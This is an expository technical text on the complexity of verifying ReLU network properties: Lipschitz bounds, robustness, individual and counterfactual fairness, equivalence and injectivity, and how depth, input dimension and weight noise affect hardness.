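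An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is easy to compute. Each layer's weights can enlarge the difference between two inputs to that layer by at most some factor, and ReLU units never enlarge it, so the product of these factors bounds the constant. For the ℓ∞ distance, a layer's factor is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any of its units. Computing all the factors takes one pass through the weights.

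For the approximate-maximum network, the factors are 2.06 and 2.05 and the bound is 4.22, about twice the true value. For the exact-maximum network, the factors are 2 and 3 and the bound is 6, but the true value is 1. The bound ranks the two networks in the wrong order. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.15, the exact-maximum network is globally robust because its output changes by at most 0.1, but the bound guarantees only that the change is at most 0.6.

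The bound is loose because it assumes that the differences one layer stretches most are the ones the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux estimate the overestimate for Euclidean distances in an idealised case, where each layer stretches one random direction far more than all others. Each activation layer then makes the product too large by a factor of about π. With five layers of weights and four activation layers between them, the product is too large by a factor of about π⁴, or nearly 100. They note that the layers of a real network are not independent, so the overestimate may be smaller.

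The product of the weight matrices' norms is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so it can prove global robustness when it is small but can't disprove it when it is large. It is fast to compute, which doesn't contradict the hardness results, because they only rule out fast methods that always find the constant exactly or within a guaranteed factor. The product does neither. For a gadget built from an unsatisfiable formula, it is positive even though the Lipschitz constant is 0.

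### The local and global proofs side by side

Wurm's original chain of reductions runs from 3SAT to global robustness, then to equivalence and only then to local robustness. His 3SAT network also gives a direct proof for local robustness, which makes the two problems easy to compare:

| | Local robustness at x₀ | Global robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Free numbers | n | 2n |
| Certificate of failure | one activation pattern and an index | two activation patterns and an index |
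| Network for the hardness proof | Wurm's 3SAT network | the same network |
| Values of ε and δ | ½ and m − ½ | ½ and m − ½ |
| Inputs that violate the property | x₀ = (½, …, ½) and a satisfying assignment | the same two inputs |

The lower-bound proof for global robustness does not use the freedom to choose the first input. All the difficulty comes from finding a satisfying assignment, which a local check around (½, …, ½) must also do. Athavale and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that verifying properties of pairs of runs notoriously takes more computation than verifying properties of single runs. The hardness proofs do not explain this extra computation or rule it out.

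A local robustness check on N at x₀ can be turned into a global check on a new network. This network clamps its inputs to the box around x₀ and outputs only the amount by which the change from N(x₀) exceeds δ. It outputs 0 at x₀, so it is constant exactly when N is locally robust, and being constant is the same as being globally robust with δ = 0. The construction adds a few units per input and output but no inputs, and it uses only one copy of N.

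In the other direction, global robustness reduces to a local check with tolerance 0. The network N′ from the reduction to equivalence outputs 0 wherever all yᵢ are ½, because both copies of N then receive the same input. N is globally robust exactly when N′ stays at 0 around such a point. But N′ contains two copies of N and has 2n inputs, and although each yᵢ needs to move by only ½, x has to range over the whole domain. The translation takes linear time, so the complexity class does not change, but a verifier can no longer use a small neighbourhood in which many units are always on or always off.

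## Hardness of certifying individual and counterfactual fairness

Individual fairness has several definitions. For a bank's loan model, it can mean that similar applicants have similar chances of approval, that an applicant's group makes no difference when all else is equal, or that the applicant would have had the same chance if born into another group. A model can satisfy one of these definitions and violate another, so a verification problem must specify which one to check.

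### Three definitions and one loan

Dwork and colleagues formalised the promise about similar applicants in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Their randomised classifier gives each applicant a probability for each outcome. The statistical distance between the outcome distributions of two applicants x and y must not exceed d(x, y), a number between 0 and 1 that measures how different they are for the task. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, the statistical distance is the difference between the two approval probabilities. This requirement is the Lipschitz condition from the first section with L = 1.

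John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020), in *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, use a pairwise test. Two applicants count as close if no feature differs by more than that feature's tolerance, and the outputs for close applicants may differ by at most δ. Protected attributes such as ethnicity can have an infinite tolerance, while the other features have a tolerance of 0 or a small positive number.

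*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) compares an applicant with who they would have been in another group. This requires a causal model, a set of equations that determine each feature from other features and unobserved background variables. Changing the applicant's group in the model also changes the features that the group affects.

Suppose that x is an applicant's income in tens of thousands, a is 0 or 1 depending on the group, and employers pay group 1 two units less for the same qualifications. The causal model is x = u − 2a, where u is what the applicant would earn without the pay gap and lies between 2 and 10. The bank considers two formulas for the approval probability, a blind score x/10 and an adjusted score (x + 2a)/10, which equals u/10.

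| | Blind score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant in group 0 with income 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Same income, group 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Counterfactual: income 4, group 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pairwise test (income fixed, δ = 0) | passes | fails |
| Counterfactual fairness | fails | passes |
| Lipschitz condition, d = income difference / 10 | passes | fails |
| Lipschitz condition, d = difference in u / 10 | fails | passes |

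Each score passes either the pairwise test or the counterfactual fairness test, but not both. The Lipschitz condition can match either result, depending on the metric d that the bank uses to measure similarity. Kusner and colleagues see this freedom as a strength, because the definition is general, and as a weakness, because it offers no unified way to choose d.

Suppose the bank replaces the blind score with a cutoff and approves everyone with an income of at least 5. This rule still passes the pairwise test with income fixed. It fails the Lipschitz condition because applicants with incomes of 4.9 and 5 are 0.01 apart, but their approval probabilities differ by 1.

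If income is given even a small tolerance, a yes-or-no decision can't depend on income at all, because a chain of small steps connects any two incomes, as the previous section showed for global robustness. For a whole-number feature, a tolerance below 1 has no effect, and a tolerance of 1 or more prevents the decision from depending on that feature. Small tolerances are therefore useful for numerical scores but not for classes. In their experiments, John and colleagues set the tolerance of every unprotected feature to 0.

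### The verification problem behind each definition

Wurm treats the Lipschitz condition as an instance of global robustness. It differs slightly because it covers pairs at every distance, but verifying either property is in coNP if linear conditions can express d. Using the violation gadget g as the approval probability shows that verifying the Lipschitz condition is also coNP-hard for L = 1 when d is the largest difference in any coordinate. The gadget is 0 everywhere unless the formula is satisfiable, in which case it rises to 1 within a distance of ½ and violates the condition. The membership and hardness results both assume that the network outputs the probability directly, without softmax.

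Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, relax the condition so that it can fail for a small fraction α of random pairs of people, and add a small slack γ to d. They do this to make learning tractable. Under mild cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task for which a simple, accurate and perfectly fair predictor exists, but no polynomial-time learner whose output must be perfectly fair can do much better than guessing. The relaxation also makes checking easier, since about 18,500 random pairs suffice to estimate the fraction of violations to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. But if nearly identical pairs make up less than α of all pairs, a predictor can treat every one of them unequally and still satisfy the relaxed condition. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that it doesn't protect single individuals or very small groups.

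The pairwise test is global robustness with a separate tolerance for each feature. If only one of 20 features may change, the verifier searches over 21 numbers instead of 40.

Counterfactual fairness with a fixed map between the two inputs leaves the verifier 20 numbers to search, the fewest of the three definitions, but it requires the most knowledge of the world. In the loan example, the map sends (x, a) to (x + 4a − 2, 1 − a), which lowers the income by 2 when the applicant moves to group 1 and raises it by 2 when the applicant moves to group 0. Because the map is affine, the first layer of the network N can absorb it, which gives another network of the same size that computes the map followed by N. The check then becomes top-1 equivalence between that network and N.

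### The proof for a fixed swap

Wurm proved in 2026 that this check is coNP-complete for ReLU networks. An instance consists of a network, a region and an affine map with rational coefficients. The map changes the protected attribute and is its own inverse. The problem is to decide whether every input in the region whose image is also in the region has the same class as its image. Membership in coNP follows from the certificate argument.

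For hardness, he adds a protected input t between 0 and 1 to the inputs z of the violation gadget. The map sends (z, t) to (z, 1 − t). The network first computes

h = ReLU(g(z) + t − 1),

which is 1 only if g(z) and t are both 1, and then the two outputs

o₁ = 1 and o₂ = ReLU(2 − 2h).

The network chooses the class with the larger output:

| Case | g(z) | t | h | o₁ | o₂ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
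| Unsatisfiable formula, any input | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Satisfying assignment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Satisfying assignment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the formula is unsatisfiable, every input is in class 2, so the network is fair. If it is satisfiable, swapping t at a satisfying assignment changes the class, so the network is unfair.

The two disagreeing inputs have t = 0 and t = 1, so the problem stays hard for a binary attribute. Since the swap leaves z unchanged, the same reduction also shows that the pairwise test is coNP-hard when all unprotected features have tolerance 0. The hardness does not come from the causal model, because the attribute does not affect any other feature in this proof.

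### What a causal model adds

The theorem covers only causal models whose counterfactual is an affine function of the input, but its coNP upper bound also holds for some other models. If group 1 earns 20% less instead of a fixed amount less, the causal equation is x = u(1 − 0.2a). The swap then multiplies income by 0.8 for one group and by 1.25 for the other. This map is not affine in x and a together, but it is affine in x for each of the two values of a. A counterexample can specify the value of a, so the problem stays in coNP. It also stays in coNP if ReLU units can express the causal equations, because those units can be added to the product network. ReLU units cannot exactly express exponential functions, and Kusner and colleagues use one in their model of law school entrance scores.

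Background variables cause a larger difficulty. Kusner and colleagues compute a counterfactual in three steps:

1. **Abduction:** infer the distribution of the background variables from what is known about the person.
2. **Action:** replace the equation for the protected attribute with the new value.
3. **Prediction:** compute the other features and the output from the changed equations.

In the loan example, x and a determine u, so abduction gives a single value of u. Now suppose that only half of all employers are prejudiced and underpay group 1, and that twice as many people have u = 4 as have u = 6. An applicant in group 1 with an income of 4 has either u = 4 and a fair employer or u = 6 and a prejudiced one. The first case is twice as likely, so in group 0 this applicant would earn 4 with probability ⅔ and 6 with probability ⅓. With a cutoff at 5, the bank refuses the actual applicant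 but would approve the counterfactual one with probability ⅓.

The full definition requires that, for every person, the output has the same distribution whichever value the attribute is set to. A single applicant can still refute fairness, but checking the counterexample now requires comparing two probabilities, each a sum over all combinations of background variables. This resembles monotonicity in Bayesian networks, which is coNPᴾᴾ-complete. The same upper bound seems plausible here if each background variable has finitely many values and rational probabilities, but Wurm's proof does not address this case. The distribution of the background variables also becomes part of the problem, so the same network could be fair at one bank and unfair at another because their applicants differ.

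The usual practical check is less demanding. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes it as generating a counterfactual record for every record in a dataset and comparing the outputs. This doesn't prove that the model is fair to anyone outside the dataset.

Even a complete proof of counterfactual fairness depends on the causal model being right. If the true pay gap in the loan example is 1 instead of 2, the counterfactual of the applicant with income 6 has income 5, and the adjusted score rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Kusner and colleagues concede that a causal model's equations are in general impossible to falsify, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

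They also give a condition under which a predictor is counterfactually fair, which is that it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly. This is easy to check because it requires only a search through the causal graph, not the equations. Like the ban on negative weights for monotonicity, the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The adjusted score is counterfactually fair even though it violates the condition by using both a and x.

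### Linear and kernel classifiers

John and colleagues describe their work, which does not cover neural networks, as the first technique for verifying individual fairness in machine learning models. For a model f, they search for the lowest value of f(x) − f(x′) over all pairs within the tolerances, and f is fair if this value is at least −δ. A lower bound of at least −δ is enough to prove fairness, so they can let whole-number features such as age take fractional values. A proof of fairness remains valid because this only adds pairs to the search, but a counterexample may match no real applicant.

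For a linear score, mixed-integer linear programming gives exact answers but can take exponential time. When the only constraints are a tolerance and a range for each feature, a much simpler calculation also works, which multiplies the size of each weight by the largest permitted change in its feature and adds the results.

The pairwise test is coNP-complete even for linear classifiers if the features are yes-or-no answers. If the features are real-valued, testing a linear classifier reduces to linear programming. To see why yes-or-no features make the test hard, suppose a bank adds up whole-number points for the features and approves members of group 0 if the total exceeds T and members of group 1 if it is at least T. This is a linear classifier in which the group is worth one point. The group changes the decision only for an applicant with exactly T points, so the classifier passes the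 test only if no such applicant can exist. Deciding whether one can exist is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

John and colleagues check a linear classifier by minimising the product of its scores for the two applicants. This product is negative when the two decisions differ. They call its quadratic form positive semi-definite, but the form also takes negative values, so the solver has to handle non-convex problems. Searching instead for one score that is at least 0 and another below 0 would keep every condition linear.

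A kernel classifier scores an input by its similarity to selected training examples. With a polynomial kernel, the score is a polynomial in the features. John and colleagues state without proof that verification is NP-hard for polynomials of degree 2 or more. They use sum-of-squares proofs to find lower bounds. For example, x² − 2x + 3 equals (x − 1)² + 2, so it is never below 2. Finding such a proof takes polynomial time if its degree is fixed. If the bound is too weak, the verifier raises the degree and tries again, but nobody knows in advance what degree will be enough, so the search may never end.

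With a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, each selected example adds a bell-shaped bump to the score, positive for one class and negative for the other. The algorithm solves one convex optimisation problem for each pair of a positive and a negative bump. It runs in time polynomial in the number of features and bumps, apart from any discrete features whose values it tries one by one. The paper claims that a "no bias" answer is correct if one ignores scores within 10⁻⁸ of 0, but its proof sketch has a gap. For each pair of bumps, the algorithm minimises a simpler function than the model's score and tests only the resulting pair of inputs, and the sketch does not explain why no other pair of inputs could be a violation.

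| Model | Guarantee claimed | Reported time per model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | correct and always conclusive | 0.1 seconds to 4 minutes |
| Polynomial kernel, degree 2 | "no bias" is correct; may be inconclusive | 10 seconds to 78 minutes |
| RBF kernel | "no bias" is correct, apart from scores near 0 | 9 seconds to 28 minutes |

These times are for models with 8 to 20 features on a machine with 32 processors. The verifier reached no conclusive result for four of the eight polynomial models. One counterexample was a 60-year-old man whose predicted income fell below $50,000 when his race changed from "White" to "Other". On German credit data, the verifier found counterexamples for two of six models, while random testing with 50,000 samples found none for any of the six.

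### Features that constrain one another

The pairwise test assumes that a protected attribute can change while everything else stays the same, but some combinations of features are impossible. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, give the example of a bonus rule with separate yes-or-no features for "male" and "female". The rule pays a bonus to men who reach their goals and to women who reach their goals. Changing only "male" from yes to no cancels a man's bonus, so the rule appears to discriminate. But everyone in the example is either male or female, so the bonus depends only on whether they reach their goals.

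Their corrected test is a version of fairness through unawareness, the requirement that a decision not use protected features. It requires that any two possible people who agree on all unprotected features get the same decision. Cooper and Bousdira prove that checking this is coNP-complete for classifiers that run in polynomial time. To prove hardness, they reduce from the coNP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of "and"s) is always true. They add a protected feature x₀ and build a classifier that outputs 1 if x₀ = 1 and the formula's truth value if x₀ = 0. The classifier ignores x₀ exactly when the formula is always true. One call to a Boolean satisfiability solver can decide the test if the classifier and the constraints can be written as formulas.

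The corrected test can still miss discrimination. In another of their examples, a company lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave, except for part-time employees who took leave both before and after the birth. Women who give birth must take both kinds of leave, and part-time men cannot take both. The rule passes the test and never refers to sex, but among part-time employees who have taken leave, it excludes every woman and no man.

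Cooper and Bousdira therefore propose judging a decision by its explanations. An explanation is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision for every possible person who shares them, and it counts only if no other explanation covers all the same people and more. For a part-time woman who took both kinds of leave, "part-time, with leave before and after the birth" explains the refusal. But "part-time and female" covers all these women as well as part-time women without leave, so only this explanation counts, and it contains a protected feature.

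A classifier is existentially fair if every decision has at least one explanation without protected features, and universally fair if no decision has an explanation with them. The quantifiers give these upper bounds:

| Test for a whole classifier | Quantifier pattern | Known complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unawareness with constraints | for all | coNP-complete |
| Universal fairness | for all, there is, for all | in Π₃ᴾ |
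| Existential fairness | for all, there is, for all, there is | in Π₄ᴾ |

Π₃ᴾ and Π₄ᴾ are classes at the third and fourth levels of the polynomial hierarchy. Existential fairness has the longer quantifier pattern because, for each person, one must find a fair explanation and then show that no unfair explanation is broader. For a single decision, testing existential fairness is in Σ₃ᴾ and testing universal fairness is in Π₃ᴾ. Cooper and Bousdira leave open whether finding a fair or an unfair explanation is complete for Σ₃ᴾ. For whole classifiers they prove only upper bounds, so completeness is open there too.

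If no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones, all three tests are equivalent and coNP-complete. Testing fairness through explanations is therefore coNP-hard in general, but its complexity could be far below the upper bounds.

### Proxies for the protected attribute

If the protected attribute is not an input, unawareness can be checked by reading the list of inputs. The check is coNP-complete only if the network receives the attribute and might ignore it. Hiding the attribute during training does not always make the network ignore it. John and colleagues trained four RBF models on data with the protected attributes set to 0 but kept those attributes as inputs, and two of the models still changed their decisions when the attributes changed.

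The main objection to unawareness is that it tests the wrong thing. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) calls it too permissive, because features such as zip codes can correlate strongly with ethnicity. Kusner and colleagues show that unawareness can also introduce unfairness. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than other drivers. An insurer who sets prices by colour alone overcharges that group. Adding race to a linear model corrects this, but the corrected model fails the pairwise test because it uses race.

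They also tested the objection on records of 21,790 law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance scores and earlier grades. They fitted a causal model with "knowledge" as a background variable and used it to generate counterfactual students. Changing race shifted the predictions of an "unaware" model, which ignored race and sex, though less than those of a model that used both. Changing sex hardly shifted the unaware model's predictions, because sex had little influence on the scores in the fitted causal model. The typical prediction error was 0.894 for the unaware model and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. This evidence depends on the fitted causal model being true.

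One reply to the objection is to protect the proxies as well. This keeps the pairwise test in coNP and only adds free variables to the search. Cooper and Bousdira warn against protecting every feature that a constraint links to a protected one. For example, only employed people can take maternity leave, but employment is not specific to women. They suggest using a causal graph and protecting the features that the original attributes influence. Some of these features may still be legitimate grounds for a decision, and they leave that judgement to experts.

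Counterfactual fairness handles proxies more precisely, because it corrects for them without banning them, as the adjusted score does with income. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) questions how much this adds to demographic parity. In the usual causal models, background variables are independent of the protected attribute, so a score computed from them has the same distribution in every group, as demographic parity requires. The paper also argues the converse, that a score satisfying demographic parity is counterfactually fair, but it has to supply a suitable causal model to do so.

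With a fixed causal model, demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. Suppose that u in the loan example is evenly spread between 2 and 10 in both groups, and that the bank uses the score u/10 for group 0 and (12 − u)/10 for group 1. Both groups then have the same distribution of scores, so demographic parity holds. But in group 1 the score falls as income rises, and an applicant with u = 9 would score 0.9 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1.

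## How depth, input dimension and architecture change the difficulty

The hardness proofs so far mostly use networks with two or three layers of ReLU units and one input per logical variable, and the weights are chosen by hand. A network that someone wants to check may instead have a single hidden layer, only three inputs, or weights from a noisy training run. Under such restrictions, problems that are all coNP-complete in general differ in difficulty, and the problem that involves only one run of the network is not always the easiest.

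### Exact equivalence with one hidden layer

Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that exact equivalence is in P for networks with one hidden layer. Such a network computes a constant plus a sum of terms aᵢ·ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ). Each term is affine except along the hyperplane wᵢ·x + bᵢ = 0, where it bends. (With one input the hyperplane is a point, and with two it is a line.) The test has four steps:

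1. Subtract one network from the other. The difference is again a network with one hidden layer, and the two networks are equivalent exactly when it is 0 everywhere.
2. Group the units that bend along the same hyperplane. Their weights and biases are multiples of a common reference, (wᵢ, bᵢ) = cᵢ·(w, b).
3. For each group, add up aᵢ·|cᵢ|. This sum measures how much the slope changes across the hyperplane. If it is not 0 for some group, the networks differ.
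4. If every sum is 0, the difference is affine, and it remains to check that its coefficients and its constant are 0.

The identity ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x is a small example. The difference between the two sides is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, and both units bend at x = 0. The first unit has a = 1 and c = 1, and the second has a = −1 and c = −1, so their slope changes at that point are 1 and −1, which cancel. The two units together equal x, so subtracting x leaves 0 and the two sides are equivalent.

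The maximum of two inputs can be written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) or, with the inputs exchanged, as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁). The difference between these two expressions has six units, which bend in pairs along the lines x₁ = x₂, x₂ = 0 and x₁ = 0. The bends in each pair cancel, leaving (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − x₁ = 0. The test needs only three sums here, whereas checking every activation pattern of the six units could involve up to 64 cases. For two networks with 1,000 units each, the test needs at most about two million comparisons between units.

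The test works because, near most points of a unit's hyperplane, all units with different hyperplanes are affine, so only units that share the hyperplane can cancel the bend. The same reasoning covers equivalence on a box, where only hyperplanes that cross the interior of the box matter. Froese and colleagues group units similarly to test whether a network with one hidden layer is convex, which requires each sum to be at least 0.

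Two separately trained networks will almost never be exactly equivalent, since their bends cancel only if the units match exactly. An engineer comparing classifiers needs ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence, and the test for exact equivalence does not extend to either.

### What stays hard with one hidden layer

Sälzer and Lange showed that reachability is NP-complete even with one hidden layer, but their proof uses several outputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that even with one hidden layer and only one output, it is NP-complete to decide whether a network ever outputs a positive value.

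The proof starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. A cut divides the vertices into two groups, and its weight is the total weight of the edges between the groups. The network has one input per vertex, and an edge of weight w between vertices i and j adds w·|xᵢ − xⱼ| to the output, which takes two ReLU units. If the inputs are 1 for the vertices in one group and 0 for the others, the output is the weight of the cut. The output is positive for some input exactly when some cut has positive weight. In a triangle with edge weights 2, −3 and −3, the three cuts weigh −1, −1 and −6, so the output is never positive. Changing one −3 to −1 raises the weight of one cut to 1, so the output is positive for some input.

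A second construction is more useful for relational properties. Froese and colleagues built this network in 2025 from the multicoloured clique problem described in the section on equivalence. Each vertex gets a whole number, and the numbers are chosen so that every pair has a different sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. The network has one input per colour. Its output f has a spike of height 1 wherever an input equals the number of a vertex of its colour, and another wherever two inputs add up to the sum of the numbers of two vertices joined by an edge. Suppose that 1 and 2 are red, 4 and 8 are blue, and the only edge joins 1 and 8. The input (1, 8) then gives f = 3, from two vertices and an edge, while (2, 8) gives f = 2, from two vertices alone.

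In general, f is never negative and is 0 when all inputs are 0. As before, its maximum is T = k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph has the required clique and at most T − 1 otherwise. The table rows marked "derivation" follow by short arguments from these facts and the certificate argument for coNP, and are not theorems quoted from a paper.

| Property, with one hidden layer | Complexity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
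| Exact equivalence | in P | Stargalla and colleagues |
| Non-interference | in P | derivation: it is exact equivalence of N(p, s) and N(p, s′) |
| Exactly equal scores after an attribute swap | in P | derivation: the first layer absorbs the swap |
| ε-equivalence | coNP-complete | derivation: compare f with the zero network, ε = T − ½ |
| Top-1 equivalence | coNP-complete | derivation: compare the scores (T − ½, 0) and (T − ½, f) |
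| Local and global robustness | coNP-complete | derivation: use f with δ = T − ½ |
| Same class after an attribute swap | coNP-complete | derivation: scores T − ½ and f − t, swap t = 0 and t = 1 |
| Monotonicity in one input | coNP-complete | derivation: explained below |

The derivation for monotonicity uses the same version of the network as the one for the Lipschitz constant. Its slope in the extra input y reaches 8T² on some piece if the clique exists, and is at most 8T² − 8T otherwise. Subtracting the network's output from (8T² − 4T)·y gives a new network that is monotone in y exactly when there is no clique. For k = 3, T is 6 and the new network's slope in y is 264 minus the old slope, so it falls to −24 somewhere if the clique exists and is at least 24 everywhere otherwise.

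With one hidden layer, comparing two whole networks exactly is easier than checking robustness around a single input, unless P = NP. Allowing a tolerance makes the comparison harder because it requires working out how large the combined effect of many bends can be, whereas an exact comparison only requires looking for one bend that does not cancel.

### Injectivity

A network is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, which matters when someone wants to recover an input from its output. Injectivity is also a property that compares two runs of one network. Froese and colleagues proved in 2024 that deciding injectivity is coNP-complete for a single ReLU layer whose units are all outputs.

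Puthawala and colleagues proved that such a layer is injective exactly when, on every piece, the weight vectors of the active units have full rank, so that the outputs of those units determine the input. The layer with outputs ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) fails this test. At (3, −1) and (3, −2) only the first unit is on, and both inputs give (3, 0, 0). A layer with four units for x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ would pass, because one unit of each pair is on whenever that coordinate is not 0.

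The hardness proof uses a directed graph with one vertex fixed at 0 and one unit ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) for each arrow from i to j. The input values rank the vertices, and a unit is active when its arrow points from a higher to a lower value. The active units determine the input if and only if their arrows connect all the vertices. Finding an input where injectivity fails therefore means finding a ranking for which these arrows leave the graph disconnected, which is NP-hard.

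Injectivity is much easier to check when there are few inputs. Trying every piece of a layer with m units and d inputs takes time of order mᵈ. The algorithm of Froese and colleagues searches for a piece where injectivity fails by choosing, one at a time, units that must be on in that piece. By Helly's theorem, it needs to consider at most d + 1 candidates at each step. Each choice adds a weight vector independent of the earlier ones, so there are at most d choices and (d + 1)ᵈ branches. For three inputs, this is at most 64 branches whether the layer has 100 units or 100,000, although the work on each branch grows polynomially with the size of the layer.

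This advantage disappears with a second hidden layer. Let f now be any network with one hidden layer, and let the new network pass x through unchanged and add the output

h(x, t) = t − 2·ReLU(t) + 2·ReLU(t − f(x)).

If f(x) is positive for some x, then t = f(x) and t = −f(x) both give h = −f(x), so the network is not injective. If f(x) is never positive, h always rises with t. Froese and colleagues point out that deciding injectivity is therefore as hard as deciding whether f is ever positive.

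The 2024 paper leaves open whether injectivity of deeper networks is in coNP. A direct argument using the product network suggests that it is. A counterexample can be specified by two activation patterns, one for each input, and an index i with xᵢ > x′ᵢ. With these fixed, equal outputs and the inequality are linear conditions, so a linear program can check them.

### Why a second hidden layer makes equivalence hard

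In a network with one hidden layer, the weights give the position of every bend. A unit in the second hidden layer receives the output g of a network with one hidden layer, and it adds bends only where g changes sign. ReLU(g) is 0 everywhere exactly when g is never positive, so testing whether ReLU(g) is equivalent to the zero network means deciding whether g is ever positive, which is the NP-complete problem from the graph cuts.

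Stargalla and colleagues also give a direct reduction from satisfiability with two hidden layers, one fewer than the violation gadget. For a formula with n variables, the network computes

ReLU(1/(n + 1) + penalty − violations).

The number of violations is the sum of ReLU(1 − s) over all clauses, where s is the sum of a clause's literal values, x for a positive literal and 1 − x for a negated one. The penalty is 0 if every input is 0 or 1 and negative otherwise. The unsatisfiable four-clause formula from the section on equivalence shows why the network needs this penalty. At (½, ½) all violations are 0, so the output would be ⅓ without the penalty. Each input of ½ contributes −½ to the penalty, which is therefore −1, and the output is 0.

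With 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network has 801 units, 800 of them in the first hidden layer. Additional layers can pass the result on unchanged, so exact equivalence is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers that is at least two.

The reduction also gives a lower bound on running time under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n. Stargalla and colleagues show that, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm running in time 2^(o(n)) can decide whether a network with n inputs and two hidden layers has more than one linear piece. The same bound applies to equivalence, because the network in their reduction has only one piece exactly when it is 0 everywhere.

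### Few inputs

The number of activation patterns that occur depends on the input dimension. With two inputs, each unit in the first hidden layer cuts the plane along a line. 100 units therefore create at most 5,051 pieces, although 2¹⁰⁰ patterns are conceivable. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes create at most about nᵈ pieces. Froese and colleagues describe an algorithm that lists the pieces layer by layer. On each piece created by the first hidden layer, the weighted sums of the next layer are affine, so that layer cuts the piece with hyperplanes again. For L hidden layers of n units, this takes time n^(L·d) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network, which is polynomial if d and L are fixed.

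Once a program has the list of pieces, linear programming can decide most of the properties. A network is monotone in an input exactly when its slope in that input is non-negative on every piece, because a line parallel to that axis passes through finitely many pieces. The search for a monotonicity violation therefore doesn't need the second point or the step t. Equivalence and attribute swaps also stay in d dimensions, since the first input determines the second. Global robustness has two free inputs, so the direct method has to check pairs of pieces in 2d dimensions.

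The table gives the largest possible number of cases for networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, calculated from the standard formula for hyperplanes:

| Check | Cases | 2 inputs | 3 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness, monotonicity | pieces of one network | 5,051 | 166,751 |
| ε- and top-1 equivalence, attribute swap | pieces on which both runs are affine | 20,101 | 1,333,501 |
| Global robustness | pairs of pieces | 25.5 million | 27.8 billion |

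Checking a Lipschitz condition does not require comparing the pairs, because only the steepest piece matters. This does not work for a fixed ε and δ, since a steep piece may be too narrow to change the output much.

Listing all of a network's linear pieces may be infeasible even when it has few inputs. The ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the bound n^(L·d) on the number of pieces is 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. This is far below the 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations of the 300 units, but no computer could list 10⁵¹ pieces.

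In the algorithm for injectivity, d affects the running time but not the exponent of the network's size. Problems with such algorithms are called fixed-parameter tractable. Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers is 0 everywhere is probably not one of them. Froese and colleagues show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of the network's size must grow at least in proportion to d. The proof depends on the clique network having only one input per colour, because a reduction with an input for every vertex would not establish hardness for small d. The same bound holds for computing the Lipschitz constant and for deciding whether the output is ever positive, even with one hidden layer.

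For networks with one hidden layer and few inputs, injectivity is easier to verify than an upper bound on the output, even though injectivity compares two runs and the bound concerns only one. The lower bounds do not settle whether global robustness needs the doubled exponent, because they ignore constant factors in the exponent and 2d differs from d only by such a factor. A better algorithm might check global robustness without going through all the pairs.

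Froese and colleagues prove that, when depth is unlimited, equivalence with the zero network is coNP-hard even with a single input. For a formula with n variables, their network treats its input as a number in base n, where each digit names a variable to set to true. With ten variables numbered 0 to 9, for example, the input 472 sets variables 4, 7 and 2 to true. Successive layers extract the digits, and later layers evaluate the formula. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent of the running time must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers.

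### Does noise in the weights make verification easy?

One can object that worst cases are unnatural, since nobody trains a network to encode a graph or a formula. One version of this objection is that the hard cases depend on exact coincidences among the weights, which random noise would destroy. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on some carefully built problems but fast on average after a small random change to their numbers.

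Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, rules out a general guarantee of this kind. In his model, an adversary chooses a network, and independent Gaussian noise then changes every weight and bias. The verifier sees the noisy network and must decide correctly whether its output stays below a threshold for every input in a box. Unless all problems in NP have fast randomised algorithms, no verifier can do this in expected polynomial time for every original network. This holds even with one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and noise whose standard deviation stays at 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) however large the network is.

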